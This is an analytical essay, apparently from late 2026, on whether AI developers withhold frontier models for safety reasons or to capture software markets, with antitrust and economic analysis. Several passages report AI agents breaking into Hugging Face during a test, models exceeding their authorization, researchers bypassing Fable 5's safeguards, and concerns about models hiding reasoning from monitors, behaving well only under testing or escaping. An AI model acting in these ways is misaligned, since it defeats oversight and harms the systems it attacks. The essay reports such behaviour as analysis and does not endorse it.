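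SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and would not provide any future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk admitted xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models.

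Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, but if the figure is right, the cut-off would have done limited damage to Cursor.

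OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX in place of the cut-off (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model on sale. In return, SpaceX accepted stronger protections on how it can use the models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

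In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (early September 2026), the market-research firm IDC interpreted OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Some details support this interpretation. OpenAI planned to withhold its newest models first, and it recommended that Cursor's users install Codex inside Cursor.

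Distrust explains the timing better. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, even after it began selling Codex. It acted only when a rival it had already accused of breaking contracts bought Cursor, and it let users keep paying for its models directly. It then agreed to supply that rival once it had stronger protections, even though Codex and Grok Build still compete. The feud between Musk and Sam Altman may also have contributed, since Musk had just lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI.

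OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and SpaceX might like OpenAI to become a customer of its data centres. Neither is confirmed, but either would have made it more expensive for OpenAI to cut off Cursor.

When OpenAI announced the cut-off, the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep adding compute for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had earlier blocked xAI's engineers, but a few months after that it was renting computing power from SpaceX. A developer may be more willing to tolerate a rival when it needs that rival's chips.

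### Casado's prediction

When Martin Casado predicted in April 2026 that only model makers would have the most powerful models, he was an investor in Cursor and sat on its board. That probably gave him a better view than most people of how model makers treat their customers, but he also stood to gain if public pressure kept access open.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor changed that interest, because Cursor now belongs to a company that makes models. Cursor would be on the winning side of the divide he described if SpaceX's models keep up with its competitors'.

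Casado's prediction has come only partly true since April. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, and Fable 5 was weaker for some customers. But Fable 5 is a version of Mythos, and Anthropic put it on general sale within months. In December OpenAI agreed to sell Astra through a direct rival's product, after announcing that it would refuse. Casado gave no date, so he may still be right. But developers would have to hold back their best models for much longer than they have so far, while their competitors' models were still too weak for customers to switch to.

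## Release limits imposed for safety or by governments

Developers that held back their best models in 2026 mostly cited the risk of hacking. A model that can fix a bug in a hospital's booking system can often also find a flaw that would let a criminal break in, and it is hard to sell one skill without the other. A developer can therefore decide to close its API solely because it fears attacks.

Suppose selling a new model would earn a developer $500 million a month, but each month there is a 2% chance that a customer uses the model for an attack that costs the developer $30 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $600 million a month, so the developer should keep the model off the market. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $150 million a month, and the developer should sell the model.

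While it waits, the developer can still use the model to write payroll programs and sell those, since customers can't use a payroll program to break into a hospital's computers. A company that only fears attacks could therefore end up withholding the model and selling products made with it, just like a company that wants to take over software markets. Outsiders see the same closed API in both cases. A developer can also have both motives, or cite danger when its main reason is something else, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

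### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, gives these abilities as the main reason for not putting the model on general sale. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy didn't require the restriction.

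Anthropic instead offered the model only to selected organisations, and only for cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic counts roughly 50 initial partners, compared with about 12 in Besanson's paper. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

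That post, dated 2 June, said Anthropic knew of no developer that had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, having doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling an attack. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The public release came 63 days after the April announcement and 105 days after Anthropic's staff got the first version.

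Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order didn't bar Anthropic's American staff from using them.

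The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. O'Brien reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose.

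The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. For five days, some companies could therefore use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use Fable 5.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limited release, and that the model's hacking ability was below Critical, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires its strongest protections. Ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait about two weeks for the public release, which came after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the model. Quartz (2026) notes that the list of approved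 customers went beyond President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked developers to volunteer their models for vetting.

In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, data generation and other work, and had no plans to sell it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release. Anthropic didn't give danger as the reason for withholding the model, and nobody outside would have known about it if the company hadn't reported it.

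That month OpenAI was also delaying GPT-6 Astra. In July, during a test, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra reached the Critical level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put Astra on general sale in September but gave its advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to give them to approved defenders later.

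OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", but kept selling the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the shelved version, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public on 30 September, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

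By November some employees were discussing much longer limits. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the sources described a debate over whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all. They worried less about hackers than about models that cheat in training and hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

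Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under discussion was to offer the most advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. If the developers built those applications themselves, customers would get finished products but no model to build on. The takeover prediction describes the same arrangement, but here people worried about safety proposed it. Neither company has adopted it, and the reports rest on unnamed sources.

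### Telling safety from strategy

A developer's behavior can help show whether it is limiting access only because it fears an attack. If so, it should restrict the dangerous skill and keep selling the rest of the model. It should also accept similar limits on its own products, let outsiders check the danger, and widen access as safeguards improve.

| Model | Was only the dangerous skill limited? | Did the developer face the same limit? | Could outsiders check the danger? | Did access widen? |
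|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No | No, its staff used the model freely | Yes | Yes, after 63 days, through Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 under the June order | No | Only its foreign staff | Yes, and some disputed it | Yes, after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | ChatGPT did, but not its staff | Mainly the government | Yes, after about two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mostly | Partly, as it paused some internal work | Partly | Yes, to more defenders |
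| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Unclear | No | A new version replaced it after about seven weeks |
| Model 2 | No | No | No | No plans |

Mythos Preview does worst on the first question. Partners could use it only for cybersecurity, the dangerous skill. A coding-tool company couldn't buy it to write ordinary software, but Anthropic's own programmers could use it every day. Anthropic says it didn't yet have classifiers good enough to separate the two uses. The release of Fable 5 supports this, because Anthropic sold the coding ability once it had those classifiers. But Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's ability to build AI, which protects its lead as well as the public.

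On the second question, the developers have some small advantages. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that pauses tasks when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action, after which the user can continue. In the API, the task stops. A company whose bookkeeping agent runs on the API would have to start the job again, while a user of OpenAI's own product might only have to click a button. This difference may have a good technical reason, since the monitor can't easily reach the person using another firm's software, but it still gives OpenAI's products an advantage.

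Anthropic gained a larger advantage in August, when it put Mythos 5 into its code-scanning service. Security companies outside Glasswing then had to compete with a product built on a model they couldn't buy. The limit helps Anthropic win customers, and it also serves a sound safety purpose, because a customer who receives a list of flaws in its own code can't use the model to find flaws in somebody else's.

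Restricted access can also be good business in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes security companies scrambling for access while the two developers decide who gets it. If safety limits do help a developer capture a market, cybersecurity seems the most likely one.

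Some limits, however, hurt the developer that imposed them. OpenAI says its stricter security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company using safety as a pretext for taking over software markets would be unlikely to slow its own research.

Outsiders can check claims about hacking unusually well because they can verify whether a software flaw exists. In one European review, the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. A claim that a model oversteps its instructions is harder to check without using the model. That may become easier because OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will test some unreleased models for signs that they work against their developer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety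 agreement with four firms*. These evaluators could confirm that a model is dangerous, but they couldn't rule out that OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it.

Wider access is only limited evidence of why a company withheld a model, because both the safety motive and the commercial one weaken when a rival catches up. Withholding a hacking skill does little for safety once attackers can get it elsewhere, and application companies lose little from being denied a coding model if they can buy an equivalent. In April Anthropic expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Eighty days later, OpenAI claimed that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test. Fable 5 had come out 17 days before that claim, so competition may have hurried its release.

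Afterwards, Anthropic sold Fable 5's coding ability to companies that compete with Claude Code but continued to block its hacking ability. That block makes good sense as a way to prevent attacks but little sense as a way to weaken Cursor. Most of the 2026 limits seem to have come from safety worries or government pressure. Model 2 fits neither explanation, and it shows that a developer can keep a useful model to itself without giving a reason.

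### The gap between insiders and the public

A limit that applies only to sales leaves the developer's staff with a model that nobody else has. The mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is itself dangerous. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument is that delaying a model's release may not protect the public from dangers that arise while the model is still inside the company. A developer puts a new model to work on AI research, and it helps build a stronger successor. If the first model has goals its makers didn't intend, it may pass them on. A safety test before the successor's release may come too late if the successor is already capable of seizing power. The successor might behave well only while people are testing it, escape from the company's computers, or help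 win the political argument for releasing it.

Delaying release also leaves politicians, businesses and outside researchers less aware of what is coming, and it concentrates power among those who have access. If the withheld model speeds up research, the gap between those with access and everyone else grows faster. The essay focuses on catastrophe, but a developer that wanted to take over software markets could use the same advantage to build products that nobody else could match.

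The main objection is that release can do immediate harm that later safeguards can't undo. Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws while few others had the model. If Anthropic had sold it to everyone in February, criminals could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. According to the essay, delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short run, but its effect over one to five years is unclear and its long-run effect is probably bad. Defenders learn from gradual releases, and one big jump could catch them unprepared.

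The author still thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But a delay of nine weeks could be worth it to prevent a much smaller harm, such as an attack that shuts a few hospitals for a week.

Release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Still, the author is "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good. A delay might also build support for slowing development itself.

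By the essay's standard, OpenAI did better with Astra than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because OpenAI held back some training and internal work as well as the release. Anthropic now seems to accept part of the argument. It responded to Mills's report by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

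### Whether a government would let a company sell AGI

The American government would probably not let a company sell the first AGI openly right away. It restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, exposed only minor flaws, and an AGI could presumably do everything that worried officials about Fable 5 and much more. The government can also act quickly. Its June order used export controls, which didn't require a new law, and Anthropic took both models offline the same day.

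However, the government lifted or eased each of the June restrictions within three weeks. Customers and security experts complained, and Stamos argued that blocking American models was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the aim was to beat China. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a long ban would cost American companies sales and only briefly keep foreign users from getting the same ability. This argument would be weaker if the AGI had no close rival.

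Federal testing before release was still voluntary in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. When officials were choosing OpenAI's customers, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that there was no law, process or oversight.

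Release rules can also push a developer towards keeping AGI for its own use. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public. New York has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. A developer that used AGI to write payroll software, and sold only the software, might never have to publish such a report.

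A government could block that route by restricting what the developer does with the model internally. The June order partly did this by barring Anthropic's foreign employees. For an AGI, officials might go further and reserve some of the computing power for defence, or allow commercial use only in approved industries. They would have to weigh these limits against the tax revenue and economic growth that wider use could bring.

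So far the US government has bargained with developers rather than taken over their models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued and kept selling Claude to other customers. OpenAI has Pentagon contracts that rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. A government that thought one company's model could decide a war might be much less willing to accept such terms.

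Trump has also suggested that the government might own part of the leading AI companies. As a shareholder, the government would profit if a developer kept AGI to itself and used it to win software markets, which could make officials slower to insist on open access. If officials delayed sales but did not restrict internal use, they would give the developer a head start over the application companies.

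## What it takes to enter many software markets at once

A developer with a head start still has to win customers. Gartner, a market-research company, forecast in late 2025 that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion is less than 5% of that, and much of the revenue comes from selling models to other software companies. The $1.4 trillion covers thousands of different products, from payroll programs to hospital record systems, and their buyers have little in common.

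### One product, step by step

Suppose a developer uses AGI to make hospital record software. Nurses would use it to look up allergies, doctors to order scans, and the finance office to bill insurers. A coding tool such as Claude Code is a useful comparison because AI developers have gone furthest in the coding market.

AGI would come closest to removing the first obstacle, which is writing the code. It could write either product and interview a hundred nurses about what the record software should do.

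The next obstacle is integration with the customer's data. A coding tool needs little of it, because it reads files already on the programmer's computer. A hospital's record software has to exchange data with laboratory machines, scanners, the pharmacy and dozens of insurers, and import decades of old records. AGI could write and test each connection quickly, but the hospital would have to give it access and the makers of the other systems would have to cooperate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a test called SaaSBench, on which current agents had difficulty configuring and connecting business systems with many parts.

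The hospital's lawyers and security staff then have to approve the software. AGI could answer a 300-question security form overnight and fix any flaws they found, but it couldn't make the hospital's committee meet sooner. The committee might also ask why it should trust a model with patient records when the developer considers that model too dangerous to sell.

Sales are slow for similar reasons. A hospital compares suppliers, calls other hospitals that use them, and waits for its current contract to end, whereas a programmer can try a coding tool and pay by card the same afternoon. AGI could do much of the sales team's work, but that would reduce the cost of selling more than the time it takes.

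Support for hospital software would get much cheaper, since an AGI could answer every nurse's question at any hour. In the first weeks after installation, a hospital would probably still want people on the wards to help.

AGI would largely leave a software developer's liability in place. If medical software misplaces a decimal point and a patient gets ten times the right dose, someone will sue. Anthropic already warns investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but a developer worth $1 trillion has more to lose from each one than a start-up does. With a coding tool, a programmer can catch mistakes by checking the change before anyone depends on it.

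The last obstacle is that switching software is difficult. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 medical centres, ordered a new record system in 2018. By April 2023 only five centres had switched, and the department paused the rest. Among other problems, the system had sent more than 11,000 medical orders to a queue that staff didn't know about. AGI could make switching easier by converting old records, checking every one and running both systems side by side for a while. But it would make the next switch easier too, so a hospital could leave the developer almost as easily as it had joined.

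| Step | What AGI would do to the obstacle | Coding tool | Hospital record software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Nearly remove it | Small to begin with | Large, with many medical and billing rules |
| Integration | Shrink it | Reads files already on the computer | Many outside systems and old records |
| Security approval | Shrink the work, leave the decision | Often one manager or security team | Lawyers, security staff and privacy law |
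| Sales | Shrink the cost more than the delay | A free trial and a card payment | Long comparisons and fixed contracts |
| Support | Shrink it a great deal | Mostly online | Online, plus help on the wards |
| Liability | Leave most of it | Programmer can check the changes | Patients can come to harm |
| Switching | Shrink it, for rivals too | Possible within a day | Retraining and moving records |

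As an invented but plausible example, suppose that without AGI the record software takes 24 months to write, 6 to integrate, 4 to get approved, 9 to sell and 12 to install in place of the old system, or 55 months in all. With AGI, the same steps take 1, 2, 3, 7 and 6 months. Writing the code is 24 times as fast, but the whole process still takes 19 months. A developer with an eight-month lead would be only two months into selling when the lead ran out. It could do some of the steps at the same time, but probably not enough of them to win many hospitals in eight months.

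AGI would help a developer enter many markets at once mainly by speeding up work that thousands of copies can do in parallel. One group of copies could write hospital software while another wrote payroll software. Adding copies would do less to speed up approvals, because each industry has its own rules and cautious buyers. Each new market would also expose the developer to another kind of lawsuit.

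A developer could skip several steps by buying a company that already has approvals, contracts and trained users. Doing this across a $1.4 trillion industry would be expensive, even for a developer with $250 billion. The developer could also sell its model to the existing suppliers. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that a company with good distribution and service can survive even when its product becomes easy to imitate. If he is right, hospital software companies' distribution and service would still be valuable after AGI made their code cheap, and the developer might earn more by supplying these companies than by building a rival business from nothing.

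### How far developers have got

Claude Code shows how quickly an AI developer can grow in an easy market, where programmers could adopt the product without the committee approval a hospital might require. It reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its launch in 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was about 18% of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

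Counts of public code suggest that Claude Code is well ahead of its competitors, but the size of the lead depends on what is counted. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers 225.8 million pieces of work that carry an AI tool's name on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and attributes 83% of them to Claude Code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* counts only pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. On an average weekday in the summer of 2026, Claude Code made 71,170 of them, OpenAI's Codex 23,258, Cursor's agents 7,426 and GitHub Copilot's agent 3,005. Claude Code's share was just under two-thirds of the total for the six tools in the index. Neither figure is a share of revenue. Most companies also keep their code private, and some tools leave no label on what they write.

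Losing first place hasn't destroyed Cursor, either, since SpaceX still agreed to pay $60 billion for it.

Anthropic's move into design did more obvious damage to a partnership. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said publicly that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications", according to The Decoder. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Field competes with Anthropic, so his account is only one side of the story. Anthropic was willing to enter a partner's market, but the episode doesn't show that it has won many of Figma's or Canva's customers.

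Anthropic's legal product competes with Harvey's. Harvey's co-founder said in the summer of 2026 that the number of tokens its platform handled had risen 14-fold in six months, according to Semafor. Its revenue may have grown much less, because jobs with more steps use more tokens. Still, usage would be unlikely to grow that much if Anthropic were driving Harvey out of the market.

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced health care versions of their assistants in January 2026. These help with tasks such as paperwork and medical questions but don't replace the hospital's record system. Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up. 龙 lists AI-assisted drug discovery among the new fields Anthropic has entered.

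OpenAI has worked on two of the harder steps. It has been combining ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser in one application, which would let it offer a new tool to people who already have the application open. It also has a subsidiary, DeployCo, that helps businesses use its models, so it is building up the staff it would need for integration. DeployCo could use that staff to prepare OpenAI to enter the markets of DeployCo's customers, or just to sell those customers more tokens.

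Investors took the threat seriously in early February 2026, when shares of software and information companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons for Cowork, its assistant for office work. One of the add-ons was for legal work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, and LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, each lost more than a tenth of its value in a day.

The fall reflected fear about future profits, because hardly any customers could have switched in so short a time. It doesn't show how much of this was fear that Anthropic would take over these markets, and how much was fear that cheap AI would let in many new competitors or let customers build their own tools. Six months later, according to Malo and colleagues, American software publishers employed 652,900 people, only about 2% fewer than at their peak in November 2022.

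Anthropic similarly warns investors that its partners, the big cloud providers, could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Google and Microsoft also sell office software. If Anthropic entered that market, it would compete with two companies that sell Claude to many of its customers and rent it chips.

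### Cheap code and market share

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from faster programming reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to help work out when each started using an AI tool. They compared each one with a programmer who was about equally active in the same week a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them were probably using AI privately.

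The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone. This is how much more programmers produced after adopting all three:

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
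| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Most of the extra code therefore never led to an extra release. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from the earlier stages of development and human work at the later ones, so more code is a poor substitute for that work.

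Their model also caps the gain. Suppose that, at first, 1% more code raises the output of the next stage by 0.5%. If the amount of human work at that stage stays the same, even unlimited code raises its output by only (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) − 1, or about 26%.

The researchers then looked at four software stores, run by Apple, Google (one for Android and one for Chrome) and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months, measured by ratings and downloads, didn't rise in any of the stores. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

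An AGI could review code and prepare releases itself, so the 26% ceiling wouldn't apply to it. The app store result would probably hold up better, because AGI doesn't give customers more time to look for new apps. But a large AI developer, unlike most app makers, can show a new product to everyone who already uses its chatbot. The study leaves out software that companies buy for their staff, so it can't show how quickly hospitals would switch.

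The best example of how much less work programming now takes is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

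Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and two other copies checked each change for mistakes without seeing the reasoning of the copy that made it. At one point, the copies kept interfering with each other's work until Sumner banned some of the commands they were using. The first complete draft had about 16,000 errors that stopped it from running, which Claude also fixed. By July the new version was running inside Claude Code on users' computers, as Willison found by searching the installed program for the names of Rust files.

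In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents for each line of the original code. That is around 600 times the cost of writing a ten-token line once at $50 per million tokens. About a fifth of the bill paid for the text Claude wrote, and the rest paid for what it read. Still, 31 cents is less than a sixth of the $2 a line in the earlier example of a fast human programmer.

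Sumner had help that the makers of most new products wouldn't have. The old version of Bun showed exactly what the new one had to do, and he could use about a million automatic checks to see whether it did. Gergely also points out that the job needed a motivated engineer who knew the program very well. And Bun already had 22 million downloads a month, so the translation didn't have to win any customers.

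In 12 days, contributors to a project called Craft and their AI agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to replace Photoshop, Word, Excel and other well-known programs. Malo and colleagues report that the median application was rated 50% ready for real work in the project's own plans. The contributors couldn't check their work against the original code, because Adobe and Microsoft don't publish it.

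The Bun translation makes it plausible that an AGI could write almost any ordinary program in days. Craft is weaker evidence against this, since a better model might complete the unfinished half. But neither project shows how an AI developer would persuade a hospital to replace a working record system.

### How customers respond

Customers can use the same cheap code to build software for themselves. Malo and colleagues list the costs a company would have to compare. Suppose it pays $1,000 a month for a project-planning tool. Over three years, that comes to $36,000, plus $4,000 to connect and manage the tool, or $40,000 in total. Building its own would cost $5,000 for the code, $6,000 for checking it, $4,000 for moving the data and $500 a month for hosting and upkeep. Including a 5% chance of a failure that costs $100,000, the expected total over the same three years is $38,000.

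At that price, few companies would build their own tool, and many would rather have their engineers work on something that brings in money. If AGI made the code free and halved the cost of checking, hosting and upkeep, the company's own tool would cost $21,000, about half as much as buying one. An AI developer selling planning tools would then compete with its own potential customers. Withholding AGI would help the developer, but only until customers could get a good enough model elsewhere.

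Some customers already build software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying software or an extra feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The survey didn't measure whether those tools worked or how much money they saved. US national accounts show no such shift up to 2025. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, the accounts value homemade software by what its programmers are paid, so they wouldn't show an increase if a team built three times as much for the same wages.

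Application companies, by contrast, need a good model to have anything to sell. According to 龙, Harvey and Cursor are training their own models, and The Information expects more companies to follow. A small model trained on thousands of contract edits could handle Harvey's routine work cheaply, leaving only the difficult questions for a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. This works well when the outside model is only somewhat better than Harvey's. But if AGI could do all of a lawyer's work, customers might no longer care that Harvey's model edits contracts cheaply.

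Using several suppliers is easier and quickly protects customers against a cut-off. Semafor reports that DeepSeek's share of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, doubled in six months. Having several suppliers protects customers only while another developer sells something comparable, so it wouldn't help if only one developer had AGI.

Some customers also worry about the data they send to AI developers. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to send AI developers all of their intellectual property to stay competitive, and that this is "very uncomfortable" when the developer might be trying to replace them. He added that he personally isn't afraid of Anthropic. Developers' terms for business customers are meant to rule out using customers' data to replace them, and a customer who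 is still worried can run an open-weight model on its own computers instead of sending data to a developer.

Refusing to share data could slow a takeover more than the other responses, at least in markets like health care. A developer can learn to write payroll software from published tax rules, but it would have trouble learning how a particular hospital's records work without seeing them. A hospital that refused would have to use a weaker model, though, and it might change its mind if patients at a nearby hospital did better after that hospital started using AGI.

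## Antitrust law, contracts and company promises

Application companies that are denied access to a model might ask a court to order the developer to provide it. Their chances depend a good deal on whether the developer has ever sold them access to that model.

### When American law lets a company refuse to sell

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, lets a company have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by shutting out competitors. It also forbids attempts to do so, which means a developer could be liable for shutting out rival coding tools before it had won the whole market. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market, and they look for power that is likely to last.

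No developer seems to have monopoly power in late 2026, when several sell frontier models. The first AGI might give its owner a monopoly, but a three-month lead could be too short to count as one. A longer lead makes it easier to take over software markets but also increases the legal risk.

The best precedent for a customer that has lost access is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a competitor owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four. In 1978 the larger company ended it, and even refused to sell its competitor lift tickets at the full retail price. The smaller company's share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $7.5 million because the larger company had given up profitable sales without a good business reason.

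*Trinko* (2004) had the opposite result. A law firm complained that Verizon, a telephone company, was filling competitors' orders for connections to its network late or badly. A 1996 telecommunications law required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law added no such duty. Verizon had never sold those connections voluntarily, so its poor service didn't show that it was giving up profit to hurt competitors. The justices also worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building networks and would leave courts to set prices. They said *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

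A federal appeals court narrowed the exception further in 2013. Microsoft had let Novell, which made the word processor WordPerfect, use an API in the unfinished Windows 95, and then withdrew access. The court ruled for Microsoft because it saw no sign that Microsoft had given up any profit, even in the short run. Under its test, a refusal to deal is illegal only if it would make no business sense apart from the harm to competition.

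### When European law does

Article 102 of the European Union's main treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. Dominance is easier to prove than monopoly power, and the EU's highest court has already considered a case much like the predicted takeover. In the early 1970s Commercial Solvents, an American company, dominated the supply of a chemical used to make a tuberculosis drug. It decided to make the drug itself and stopped supplying Zoja, an Italian drug maker. The court ruled in 1974 that a dominant supplier can't eliminate an existing customer as a competitor by cutting off its supply just because the supplier wants to enter the customer's market.

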